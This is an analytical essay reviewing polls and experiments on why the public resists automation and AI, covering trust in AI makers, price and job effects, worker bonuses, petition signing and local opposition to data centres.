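The figures companies hear most often come from the public relations firm Edelman, which polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025 and published the results that November. Edelman has a commercial reason to conclude that AI companies' problem is a lack of public trust, because its page about the poll ends by offering businesses the help of its AI advisory team.

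Among Americans who trusted AI, 43 percent embraced its growing use and 14 percent rejected it. Among those who distrusted AI, 3 percent embraced it and 74 percent rejected it. This large gap is unsurprising because the two questions are nearly the same. The trust question was also about the technology, not the people who make it. Edelman distinguishes the two and notes that trust in the technology sector was 26 points higher than trust in AI.

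Another question in the poll comes closer to measuring trust in the people in charge. Respondents had to say whether they thought business leaders would be fully honest with employees about job cuts caused by generative AI.

| Country | Leaders won't be fully honest about job cuts | Reject the growing use of AI | Embrace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 49% | 17% |
| Britain | 69% | 46% | 18% |
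| Germany | 62% | 42% | 16% |
| Brazil | 56% | 24% | 35% |
| China | 39% | 10% | 54% |

The five countries rank in the same order for suspicion of leaders and for rejection of AI. The claim predicts this, but five countries is a small sample. Americans, Britons and Germans also have less hope of becoming richer than Chinese people do, and that alone could explain both rankings. Comparing people who believe business leaders with people who don't within each country would be more informative, but Edelman did not publish that comparison.

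Edelman also asked employees what would make them more enthusiastic about AI. Nearly six in ten Americans said it would help to feel sure that their employer was using AI to raise productivity and not to eliminate jobs. Almost as many said good training would help. But people are not very good at predicting their own reactions, and these answers don't show whether any employer could convince them of its intentions.

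### Prices, jobs and fairness

Experiments avoid the problem of which attitude came first, because they randomly assign what each person reads. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, ran one in March 2022 with 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Everyone read about a manufacturer that introduced a labour-saving technology, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the decision was fair.

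A sixth of the sample read only about the costs, in the words of a worker who expected up to 150 people to lose their jobs. Their average rating was 3.23. Another sixth read, without any numbers, that some jobs would go, others would appear, and prices could fall. Their average was 3.68. The remaining two-thirds took part in a conjoint experiment, in which each person saw four tables with randomly drawn entries for the firm's product, its price, and the jobs and wages of high-skilled and low-skilled workers. Their average was 3.37.

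The conjoint results take some care to read. One table might describe a carmaker whose cars fall in price from $25,000 to $12,500 while half its 200 low-skilled workers lose their jobs. Another might describe a phone maker whose prices stay the same. To find out how much price matters, the researchers took every table with a price cut of 50 percent, whatever else it contained, and averaged the ratings. Then they did the same for tables with no price cut:

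average rating with prices cut by half = 3.52

average rating with no price cut = 3.19

effect of the price cut = 3.52 − 3.19 = 0.33 points

The other rows were filled in at random, so the price cut must account for the difference. The margin of error on each average was about 0.03 or 0.04 points, far too small to explain a difference of a third of a point. That difference is equivalent to one respondent in three moving up a step, say from neutral to agreeing that the decision was fair.

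Price affected people's judgments more than any other feature. Job losses and wage cuts also mattered, while wage rises made little difference. But this ranking depends on the range of values the researchers chose. They tested price cuts of up to half, which few real machines have delivered at once, and a cut of 5 percent might have mattered less than the loss of fifty jobs.

The type of firm, which was a maker of cars, planes, phones or vaccines, made no difference. This leaves open whether people care who automates, because the tables did not include who owned the firm, how it had treated its workers before, or whether anyone trusted it. People may trust a carmaker and a vaccine maker equally, so the type of firm could make no difference even if trust matters.

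The price result supports the view that people care about who gets the gains, because lower prices are the one way of sharing them that reaches people who don't work for the firm. But respondents were told of the price cut as a fact, so they did not have to believe a promise. The result is therefore good evidence that the outcomes people expect affect their acceptance, but it doesn't show whether distrust affects what they expect.

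People who read the version without numbers, which said only that prices "could" fall, judged the firm's decision fairer than people who saw actual figures. Magistro and colleagues suspect that the first group imagined larger gains than the tables contained. If so, those readers may not have generally assumed that firms pocket the savings. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) similarly found that Americans who read a story about automation did not see it as particularly unfair to workers and thought firms justified in automating. However, both experiments came before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and an unnamed manufacturer may arouse less suspicion than a famous AI company would today.

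Judgments of fairness were also poor predictors of what people wanted from government. Magistro and colleagues asked about eight policies, including a basic income and a tax on automation. Retraining was the most popular in all three groups, and no version of the story changed support for any of the policies.

### Better machines

Some people resist automation because they doubt that the machine can do the job. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested how much this doubt matters in a study of 2,357 American adults, who rated a sample of 940 occupations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that when participants went from considering the AI of the time to imagining one that did each job better and more cheaply than a person, the share of occupations for which the public supported automation rose from 30 to 58 percent.

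The 58 percent is a share of occupations, not the share of Americans who support automation. When people imagine excellent machines, they would automate somewhat more than half of the kinds of job on the list, including clerks and data entry workers. Every participant also answered both questions, one after the other, and some may have raised their second answer because the change in wording made a higher answer seem expected.

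Nothing about the makers changed between the two questions, so doubts about the technology's performance alone explain a good deal of the resistance. Friis and Riley found that people objected on principle to automating a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the machine was. But the group that still lacked public support was larger, at 42 percent of occupations. People may have wanted to protect the jobs, or doubted that the savings would reach them, and distrust of the makers could add to that doubt. The experiment did not separate these reasons.

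### A bonus and a say

If people resist automation because they expect others to keep the gains, offering them a share should help. Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, using a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, over half of them American. The polling firm Ipsos conducted the survey in January 2024. Amazon, one of the world's largest users of warehouse robots, sponsored it, though the researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed it independently.

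The workers read about an imaginary technology called Alpha that their employer was about to introduce. A random third read nothing more, another third read that they could give their views on how best to use it, and the rest read that they would earn a bonus if Alpha made them more productive. Everyone then rated how Alpha would affect their safety, pay, control over their work, career prospects and job security on five-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

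The bonus raised the average by 0.05 points, more than chance would easily produce. The offer of a say lowered it by 0.03 points, which could be chance. The bonus's effect was very small, since individual workers typically differed from the average by about 0.75 points, and it gives managers little reason to expect a financial stake to win over a hostile workforce. Workers who read about the bonus also felt more secure in their jobs. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that they may have taken it as a sign that the firm was healthy or valued its staff.

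The offer of a say may have failed because it was only a sentence in a survey. Workers know that an employer who invites suggestions can ignore them. A seat on the board or a union veto would be harder to ignore, but the workers were offered neither. The bonus was also small compared with the shares and dividends in the plans for a post-work economy. A worker gets it only if she still has the job, so it doesn't help someone whom Alpha replaces.

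Outside the experiment, workers who felt that their employer valued them expected more good from automation, even among people with similar jobs, ages and levels of job satisfaction. This result is the closest to the claim about trust, because employers would decide how to use the machine. It is still a correlation, and these workers may be right to expect more, since a good employer may be more likely to introduce technology in ways that help its workers.

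### Words and signatures

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured both people's opinions and their actions. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read either nothing or a statement by an invented politician. The statement said that AI and automation would create jobs and raise productivity, that they would destroy jobs and worsen conditions, or, in a balanced version, both.

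Among participants who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects had vanished. The statements described the technology's effects on the economy but did not vary who owned it or how trustworthy the owners were.

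The survey then offered three petitions that matched the statements, which people could sign on the website Change.org. Almost 43 percent of the sample said they would sign one. About 3 percent did:

3 ÷ 43 ≈ 0.07

Roughly seven in every hundred people who said they would sign the petition did. Part of the gap came from the survey's design. People stated their intention in the middle, but the link to the petition appeared only at the end because the polling company would not allow it earlier, and some people had probably lost interest by then. Even so, the number of people who say they would act on their views about AI is a very poor estimate of the number who will.

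The pessimistic statement had no detectable effect on people's willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced ones each reduced it by about 3 percentage points. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. Because even the signers mostly wanted something moderate, Battiston and colleagues conclude that populist parties have had little to gain from attacking AI. They collected their data before the attacks on Sam Altman's home and the fights over data centres of 2026, and parties may now see more to gain.

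### Data centres

AI companies need data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, to train and run their models. Because residents can oppose a data centre at a planning meeting, these buildings are the best current case of people acting against AI. According to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, public opposition has stopped billions of dollars' worth of projects and stalled many more. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) describes how local moratoriums and new laws are spreading.

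People do oppose data centers, but for mixed reasons. In May 2026, Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* asked 1,000 people what they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community, and let them choose several answers. The most common was higher energy or water prices, at 58.8 percent, a concern that might also lead someone to oppose a brewery. Environmental harm followed at 50.4 percent, then job losses from AI or automation at 43.7 percent, while 36.5 percent chose AI changing society for the worse. The survey did not offer distrust of the company as an answer.

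A YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025 supports this simpler reading. According to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), about 40 percent supported a data centre in their area and 32 percent opposed one. Car factories and warehouses were more popular, while 23 percent supported petrochemical plants and 52 percent opposed them. Concern about quality of life counted twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concludes in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that Americans judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects.

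Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026, however. Seb Wride of the research firm Public First said, in a statement quoted by Route Fifty, that this reflected growing concern about AI in general. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives some good evidence for his view. In the poll it reports, 42 percent of Americans supported building more data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24 percent opposed it. For data centres that train AI models, 31 percent were in favour and 33 percent against, so net support was 20 points lower. A few respondents may have known that training uses more electricity, but most of the gap probably reflects attitudes to AI. The comparison separates dislike of AI from dislike of big buildings, but it can't separate dislike of AI from distrust of its makers,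 because the question didn't vary who owned the data centres.

Companies have responded with promises. In June 2026, Google promised to replenish water and report each site's water use every year. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, notes that such commitments are voluntary and that the companies control their terms. This is the commitment problem on a small scale, because a town loses most of its leverage once the data centre is built.

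Paying people in advance would avoid that problem. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, the median person who did not support a local data centre wanted $10,000 to change their mind. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. The figure is probably too high, since people have reason to ask for more when a rich company might see their answers. But it suggests that many opponents would accept a data centre on the right terms. Someone who thought the company's purpose was evil would be unlikely to consent for $10,000.

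### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to vary who builds or owns a machine that replaces workers while keeping its effects on jobs, pay and prices the same. The closest studies each lack part of this design.

*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* used a vignette and a conjoint experiment to study public opinion on data centres in Germany. Reminding people of digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own computing, only marginally raised support for building more of them. But sovereignty concerns nationality and security, and someone may prefer a German company to an American one without thinking that either would share its profits.

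Interviews offer more direct evidence that the owner matters, but only for software that handles personal data. In *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (2025), participants trusted workplaces, schools and clubs with their data more than big technology companies, citing these organisations' different incentives and smaller scale. The interviews don't measure how common this reasoning is, and trusting a school with personal data doesn't involve the risk of losing a job to automation.

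*What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that, in a poll for Politico, views of data centre projects shifted when the question linked them to President Trump. This is good evidence that feelings about a person can carry over to a project he supports. But most Americans have strong feelings about Trump, while Morning Consult found that most have no opinion of several AI companies, so a company's name might have a much weaker effect.

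A proper test would need to do more than swap the owner's name. If a story guarantees the same jobs and pay whoever owns the robots, respondents have nothing left to distrust the owner about, apart from disliking the company itself. The test therefore has to vary how secure the benefit is as well. Suppose four random groups read about a warehouse that brings in robots and gives its workers a shorter week on full pay, and these shares find the change acceptable (the numbers are invented):

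| Owner of the robots | A law guarantees the shorter week | The owner only promises it |
|---|---|---|
| A local cooperative | 60% | 55% |
| A large technology company | 58% | 40% |

When the law guarantees the benefit, the company does 2 points worse than the cooperative, which measures dislike of the company as such. Replacing the law with a promise costs the cooperative 5 points and the company 18:

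effect of distrusting the company's promise = (58 − 40) − (60 − 55) = 13 points

If real people answered like this, the results would show that distrust reduces acceptance and that a law removes nearly all of the reduction. If the company also lost only 5 points, the results would show that people are wary of promises in general and that the company's reputation does not matter. Such a survey would cost little more than many that researchers have already run.

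### Other reasons to oppose automation

There is better causal evidence for the effects of fear for one's own job than for the effects of distrust. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh asked a representative sample of American workers how likely they were to lose their job to robots or AI. Those who were more afraid were more inclined to join a union, wanted higher taxes and more government support, and held more populist attitudes. Golin and Rauh also show that the fear itself changes workers' policy preferences and plans. Since populist attitudes include suspicion of elites, fear for one's job may well produce some of the distrust that seems to explain opposition to automation.

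However, most people who worry about automation are not worried mainly for themselves. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) found that a majority of Americans and Germans saw automation as a major threat to employment overall, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Accurate information about the likely effects on jobs reduced these concerns. The statements in the petition experiment also changed what people wanted from politicians without changing how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs. In Edelman's poll, 50 percent of employees who thought AI was making their job more secure embraced it, compared with 21 percent of those who thought it was making their job less secure. But 43 percent of employees who expected AI to do their entire current job soon embraced it, compared with 26 percent of those who did not expect this.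 Some of the first group probably expected to move on to a better job.

General caution is another possible explanation. In the survey of workers in nine countries, people who said they usually trust others until given a reason not to expected more good from automation. Someone who is wary of everyone will be wary of both AI companies and robots, without either attitude necessarily causing the other. But caution can't be the whole explanation. Among otherwise similar people in the 2023 American survey, those with more trust in AI companies wanted fewer restrictions on AI, while those with more trust in government wanted more. A general tendency to trust would push both in the same direction. People are also selective about technology. Edelman has found them four times as likely to be enthusiastic about green energy as to reject it, while the opposite was true of genetically modified food.

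Party politics probably matters more in America than elsewhere, but the evidence is mixed. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, which grouped people by what they thought AI would do to prices, products and jobs. Those who felt threatened believed companies would replace workers simply to save money, and they favoured heavy regulation or bans to protect existing jobs. More optimistic people preferred help with retraining. These beliefs were associated with party preferences. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between ideology and support for regulating AI across their seven countries, and the effects of politicians' statements in the petition experiment did not differ by ideology either. Parties may be only starting to divide over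 AI, in which case voters could soon learn from their party whom to distrust.

The last possibility is that the claim reverses cause and effect, and people distrust the makers because they dislike what the makers are making. The picker might have no opinion of the robot company until she hears that its robots are coming to her warehouse. In the 2023 data, trust in AI technology predicted opposition to restrictions more strongly than trust in the companies did, with coefficients of 0.37 and 0.27 for slowing AI, though people who trusted one also tended to trust the other. It also fits this explanation that people trust "technology" a good deal more than "AI companies", even though many of the best-known AI products come from firms such as Google and Microsoft, which people had known for decades. If distrust began with the firms and spread to their products, it would be hard to explain why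 the same firms seem less trustworthy when a pollster mentions AI.
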